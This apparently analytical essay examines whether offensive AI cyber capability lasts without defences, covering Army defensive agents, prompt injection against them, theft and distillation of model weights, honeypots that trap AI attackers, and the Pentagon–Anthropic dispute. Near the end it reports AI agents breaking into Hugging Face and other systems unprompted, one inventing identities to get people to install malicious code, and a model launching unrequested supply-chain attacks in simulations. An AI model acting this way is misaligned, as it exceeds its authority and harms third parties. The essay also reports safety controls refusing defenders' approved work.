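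More than 100 companies applied, and Pugh said on 12 October that the Army expected to announce awards to two of them that Friday (MeriTalk (2026)). Griffin is a pilot, so protecting the whole Army network will take longer.

Cost may limit the use of agents as much as lack of trust does. The Army has told companies to keep token costs down, and Eubank's command avoids commercial frontier models, partly because of their price. An agent that read a billion tokens of network records a day at $1 per million tokens would cost $365,000 a year for the reading alone.

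### Why attackers would target defensive agents

An agent that defends a network has to be able to see most of it and change much of it. An attacker who took over the agent would have the same access. Attackers already target ordinary software with this kind of access. In November, they exploited a critical flaw in Puppet Enterprise, which organisations use to configure large numbers of machines from one place. In the same month, someone hid a program that steals passwords and keys in two releases of Microsoft's official framework for building agents.

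Defensive agents also have to read what attackers leave behind, including suspicious files and network records, so they are unusually exposed to prompt injection. An attacker might also be able to exploit the agent's normal rules without giving it instructions. If the agent disconnects a laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 0.5 percent, false signs of infection on a thousand laptops could shut down a headquarters. Limiting how many machines the agent may disconnect per hour would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real attack of that size.

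Eubank says agents that make mistakes get retrained. Retraining may not make them harder to manipulate, because university researchers found that training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack in three of four tests.

Griffin's design offers some protection because its agents will act through existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender. The Army can restrict which commands those tools accept, even from a manipulated agent.

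### Defenders who cannot get the best models

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. But safety controls on the commercial models it tried blocked the requests, which contained the attacker's commands and exploits. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours instead of days.

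*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) argues from this case that the rules bind only defenders, because attackers use stolen accounts and unrestricted models. Ondrejka wants verified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors to have full access, with every action logged. He also suggests measuring how long authorised defenders wait for access and how often models refuse approved work. He works for a company that sells military planning software, and he acknowledges its commercial interest.

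He also concedes that a model that can explain an exploit to a defender can explain it to an attacker, and that intruders can steal a defender's login. The checks on who gets access are not always strict. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, an engineer who looks for flaws as a hobby, joined a tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours, the model found a flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but someone else might have sold it. He later complained that OpenAI had weakened the model available to his tier.

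Access has widened since the summer. By June, OpenAI had agreed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. This helps with costs like the roughly $5,000 of his own money that Justicz spent finding several exploits. But a small waterworks that receives free credits still needs someone who can check the findings and install the patches.

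Governments cannot send data from classified networks to a commercial service, so they need models that run on their own machines. Ondrejka says the best freely downloadable models increasingly come from China. A military that refuses to use Chinese models has to negotiate special arrangements with American companies or accept a weaker model.

### Measures that need no AI

Some defences work whether or not a patch arrives in time. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for much of Britain's exposure. Most of the remedies are old.

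One defence is to connect fewer systems to the internet. According to ITPro, 88 percent of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote access service. An organisation that takes an old supplier portal offline no longer has to rush to patch it. Stronger login checks would help against stolen passwords.

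Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the connections between them, which limits how far an intruder can go. If a base has 1,000 machines on one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to reach the other 999. If the base divides them into 20 equal groups and blocks traffic between the groups, the intruder can reach only 49 directly. Segmentation is particularly useful for equipment that nobody can patch. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell advises separating such equipment from other systems, restricting access with firewalls and watching for unusual activity.

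Backups let an organisation recover after an attacker deletes or encrypts its data, but only if they work. Thornton recommends restoring them as a test. At least one copy should be out of reach of both an intruder with an administrator's password and any defensive agent that can delete files.

Staff can work manually until the computers are restored. Thornton advises testing whether an organisation can keep working without its important systems, and agreeing beforehand who may order a shutdown that interrupts services. Transcom could spend a day moving cargo using telephones and printed lists. The exercise would take staff time and delay some deliveries, but it would show which flights and supplies the command could still manage if it had to disconnect its booking system for a week.

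## Whether offensive AI capability lasts without defences

According to the fragility argument, a state with strong attacking agents and weak defences will not keep its advantage for long. The evidence on the argument's five premises is uneven. The public record of stolen offensive tools is detailed, but governments seldom explain why they decided against an attack, and experiments on deceiving AI attackers are recent and mostly small.

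### Premises 1 and 2: exposure and restraint

Premise 1, that a state which depends on networks gives its rivals more to hit, is hard to dispute. Premise 2 says that fear of such a reply makes the state's own threats hard to believe. That is a claim about how leaders behave, and three American decisions offer some evidence:

- Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US officials planned a cyberattack on the country's financial system. The Bush administration dropped the plan, reportedly because it feared that the damage would spread to banks elsewhere.
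- In 2011 officials considered disabling Libya's air defences with a cyberattack. They decided against it, reportedly in part because Russia or China might treat it as a precedent.
- In December 2016, after Russia's hacking during the US election, President Obama said that the United States was more vulnerable than some other countries because its economy was more digital. His government responded mainly with sanctions and by expelling Russian officials.

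Only the 2016 case comes close to fitting premise 2, and Obama had other reasons for caution. The US still carried out covert operations against Iran's centrifuges and North Korea's missiles. Exposure seems to discourage large, open attacks much more than covert ones.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has argued that armed forces that depend heavily on digital systems have a reason to strike first, before an enemy disables those systems. A state whose systems are vulnerable may therefore be more dangerous in a crisis, even if it is more cautious in peacetime.

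AI could weaken restraint further. In interviews that Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) conducted for OpenAI, some senior national security officials warned that AI makes war politically easier and gives leaders less time to decide. Their paper, *AI and International Security*, lists AI's effect on the offence-defence balance, and so on deterrence, among the questions nobody can yet answer.

North Korea is the strongest evidence that offensive capability can last without an expensive defensive programme. Western governments blame it for attacking Sony Pictures in 2014 and releasing the WannaCry worm in 2017, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Sanctions and indictments haven't stopped it, and it has little online infrastructure to attack in return. In January 2022 an American hacker working alone repeatedly knocked the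 country's few public websites offline, but most North Koreans would not have noticed because they have no access to the global internet.

The United States has long had the reverse combination, with excellent offence and weak defences, yet nobody has carried out a catastrophic cyberattack on it. Supporters of offence can reasonably cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sixteen years have passed since Clarke and Knake published their warning. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 4 percent in each of those years, the country would still have had an even chance of escaping one:

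0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52

Even a risk of 17 percent a year would have left about a 5 percent chance of escape, so the record rules out only very high risks.

This evidence also comes from years when the United States was not at war with Russia or China. The fragility argument mainly concerns such a war, and US officials think Volt Typhoon's hidden access to power and water systems is meant for one. In peacetime, a rival contemplating an attack on those systems has to consider American bombers and nuclear missiles as well as hackers, so its restraint can't be attributed to offensive cyber capability alone.

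### Premise 3: what happened to EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It then lost control of the tool, and the consequences followed within four months of 2017:

1. **14 March.** Microsoft released a patch, reportedly after the NSA had warned it.
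2. **14 April.** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on the internet.
3. **12 May.** WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million.
4. **27 June.** NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, using EternalBlue among other methods. It cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House blamed the Russian military and estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

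WannaCry and NotPetya are strong evidence that a state can lose a weapon and see others use it against its allies. They also support putting defences first, because Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck. The patch gave less protection against NotPetya, which could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines.

But the NSA used EternalBlue for five years before losing it, which is a long time in espionage, and most of the damage fell on other people. An agency that counts only its own gains and losses might again choose to keep such a vulnerability secret.

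A rival may be able to copy an offensive tool by observing its use, without needing a leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it had observed during an American attack.

Rivals can also find the same flaw independently. RAND researchers who studied about 200 zero-day exploits estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile's flaws each year. At that rate, a state would lose about a quarter of its stockpile in five years (1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25). If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, the state would lose about 97 percent over the same period. Nobody has measured the rate since models such as Mythos appeared, but it should rise when both sides search with similar models.

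### Stealing or copying a model

A patch makes an exploit useless on every machine where someone installs it, but a thief who has stolen an AI model can use it to look for other flaws. The original owner can use the same model to find and fix those flaws first, if the owner has the staff to install the patches.

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weights. At one byte per parameter, Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, would fill about 501 gigabytes. Operators can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the servers.

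| Rate at which the thief can send data out | Time to copy 501 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second | About 67 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 19 months |

The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. It is also hard to apply where a model has to send answers to millions of customers.

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights, according to the attackers each should stop:

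| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that no laboratory could reach the fifth level at the time without help from governments. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. This standard roughly matches RAND's third level, while a model that is valuable as a weapon will attract the attackers in the fourth and fifth. Laboratories have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has improved since.

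A rival can also copy some of a model's skill without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A state that keeps its offensive model on a classified network avoids this problem, but most such models start as commercial products with many users.

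An agent such as ECHOTRIBBLE can't query a model on a server at home from inside an air-gapped network, so it has to carry its own. A victim who captures the machine before the agent deletes itself may get the model's weights as well as the attack code. The Army can reduce the loss by sending a small model, but the agent will be less capable.

Premise 3 is therefore well supported, although theft may matter less than imitation. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind leading models in hacking skills, a rival that steals nothing will still have similar tools within a year. An offensive lead can last longer only if it depends on things that are harder to copy, such as people who understand how a target's power grid works or years of access to a particular network.

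### Premise 4: traps for AI attackers

A honeypot is a fake system built to attract intruders. A canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when used. Both should work well against an agent that reads everything it finds, and some early results were encouraging.

In *Perry* (2025), an attacking agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data from an undefended test network in 2 of 10 runs. It failed in all 30 runs against three arrangements of decoys, and directed about 90 percent of its commands at fake resources. The diverted commands are the stronger finding, because the agent rarely succeeded even without decoys. If decoys made no difference, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of getting the same pattern of thefts.

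AgentSnare, a later system, lures an agent into a fake machine simulated by a language model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSnare's report that attackers exploited nothing real in 15 tasks, with three tries at each.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked how much of the protection comes from the decoys and how much from ordinary repairs. In a first trial, an agent ignored every decoy because a real leaked key was easier to reach. He then ran 60 sessions with another small model against a server that leaked the key, one without the leak, and one that offered a canary credential in place of the key.

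| What the server offered | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the server cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped all the thefts, so the trap prevented no additional ones. The trap did provide detection, which a defender needs to find out who is attacking. The experiment used small models in a laboratory, and a stronger agent might have found another way in after the leak was closed. Early detection would then have prevented some thefts too.

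Ghifiardi also found that decoys can lock out an organisation's own agents. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Defenders have assumed that only intruders touch decoys, but legitimate agents can also use them while exploring or by mistake. A network with 100,000 staff-built agents could produce many such false alarms, so Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

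The most serious evidence against relying on decoys comes from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), which tested attacking agents with and without instructions on how to recognise common honeypots. Both groups saw the same technical clues, but the agents without instructions identified only 19 percent of the honeypots. The instructed agents identified 97 percent, and they mistook the real service for a fake only 0.7 percent of the time. The agents could also attack the honeypots they recognised, disabling one kind and making another report false information.

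Suppose a base has 1,000 real machines and 50 honeypots, and an intruder visits 100 machines that it classifies as real. The intruder has about a 98 percent chance of entering at least one honeypot at the lower rate of recognition, and about a 14 percent chance at the higher rate.

That calculation assumes that the base uses well-known, freely available honeypots, as the experiment did. Custom decoys would be harder to recognise. A canary credential may be harder still, since it is a string of characters with no software for an attacker to identify. Avoiding anything suspicious can also slow attackers down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional testers who made less progress when they merely knew that decoys might be present.

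Defenders can also plant text that tells the agent to reveal itself or sabotage its own attack. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces such honeypots to late 2024, but notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. This training protects Transcom's logistics agent from instructions planted in a supplier's email, but it also protects an attacking agent from a defender's trap. Defenders have some advantages, because they control the whole environment and can leave text in thousands of files. But they don't know which model they will face, and a hostile state can practise against planted text before it attacks.

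The US Army is interested in these methods but has shown no results. An exercise in April 2026 explored how to lure and manipulate hostile agents and combine this with automated defence, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). In August, Pugh linked the idea to Panoptic Junction, an Army project that already identifies possible threats. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, he asked, "how are we leveraging agentic deception agents?" He later described decoys that would make attackers waste their tokens. This fits the finding in *Perry*, though an attacker with a cheap open-weight model can afford to waste many tokens.

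Premise 4 is therefore partly true. Defenders can often detect and delay AI attackers, but it is much less certain that they can turn them against their owners. An attacker who prepares for deception will avoid much of it.

### Premise 5: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Offensive programmes use the same suppliers as other military programmes, and a 2026 dispute with one of them, Anthropic, showed how much the Pentagon depended on it. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In February it was still the only frontier model on them, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026).

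After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. The company called the question routine, but the Pentagon saw a possible threat to its access to Claude. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma, 2026).

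Negotiations then broke down. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military work after a six-month phase-out.

Removing Claude was expensive. Air Force Times (2026) reports that staff went back to doing some tasks by hand in Excel and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its targeting and intelligence platform. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The military meanwhile kept using Claude in its war with Iran. It planned to finish the removal by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

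Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*,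 2026).

The case is good evidence that the military depends on its suppliers, but no enemy was involved, so it is poor evidence of fragility under attack. An enemy who disabled a supplier's data centre could cause a similar interruption without six months' notice. A military that loses access to Mythos loses a defensive tool as well as an offensive one. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of the harm the exclusion could do.

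Michael responded by bringing in several companies on the same terms. This helps if one of them withdraws or goes bankrupt, but less if they all rely on the same cloud services or chips. A spare model is also of little use in a war if it still needs a year of certification.

### Agents that act outside their orders

All five premises assume that an offensive agent at least attacks the target its owner chose. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that.

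In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and stole data over several days. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the attack and that OpenAI took longer to realise its own agents were responsible. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 others asked it to preserve its records. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In another case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade real people to install malicious code.

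None of these agents belonged to an armed force, and nobody had ordered the attacks. The victims' losses appear modest compared with those caused by NotPetya. But ExecutiveGov reports that Mathew of the Defense Intelligence Agency took the incidents as a sign that future large attacks may increasingly come from agents instead of human hackers.

In September, the UK's AISI reported a related tendency in simulations. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may be because Astra is better at completing such attacks, rather than more inclined to try them. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the figures have little relevance to ordinary customers. They may be more relevant to armed forces, which would have to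 switch off the same safeguards to use a model for attack.

Small risks add up over many missions, as they do with planted text. If each mission has an independent 1 percent chance of hitting an unintended target, a force that runs 100 missions has about a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one.

The consequences would also be worse for a state than for a company. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face what had happened and face an investigation. But if an American agent damaged a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would have to decide, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, whether to believe that the United States had not intended it. The strength of American defences would determine how far the agent got if it damaged an American hospital instead.

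This drawback grows with the agent's skill, so a larger offensive lead makes it worse. The Army has begun to consider how much risk to accept. Breaking Defense reported that after the April exercise, Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents, but he was discussing agents that defend the Army's own networks.

### For which states offence is fragile

How much the argument matters depends on what a state has connected and where it gets its models.

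| Kind of state | Where it is fragile | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Highly connected, with leading AI companies, such as the United States | Rivals have many targets and want to steal or copy its models | It gets new models first and has other ways to retaliate |
| Highly connected, using other countries' models, like many US allies | It has many targets, and a foreign company or government can cut off its access | It may share an ally's intelligence and defences |
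| Connected, but able to isolate its internet, with its own AI companies, such as China | Its industry and ports still depend on networks | It can imitate leading models and limit some outside access |
| Barely connected, with skilled attackers, such as North Korea | Its hackers depend on foreign networks and ways to launder money | Retaliation in kind does little, and leaked tools help it |

For the United States, premises 1 and 3 hold well enough to support the core of the argument. It has more to lose than most of its rivals, and any lead in AI-driven attack is likely to be short. Offence is still useful, because a six-month lead could decide a short war and a spy service can gain a great deal before a tool leaks. But a short lead is a poor basis for a strategy that leaves power stations and small suppliers exposed for years.

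The same spread of tools is an opportunity for North Korea, which can use leaked exploits and open-weight models without worrying much about others using them against it. Threats of retaliation in kind won't change that, so its potential victims must rely on defence, sanctions and the recovery of stolen money.

Offensive work still helps defence. People who know how to break into networks are the best placed to test their own. Pugh's third project, alongside Griffin and Panoptic Junction, will use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. Operations abroad can also reveal a rival's tools and targets, which is an aim of persistent engagement.

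Disruption can also delay attackers. In December 2023 the FBI, under a court order, removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers in the United States. The operation forced the hackers to rebuild, but the group was still active in 2026. Whether such a delay improves security depends on how defenders use it.
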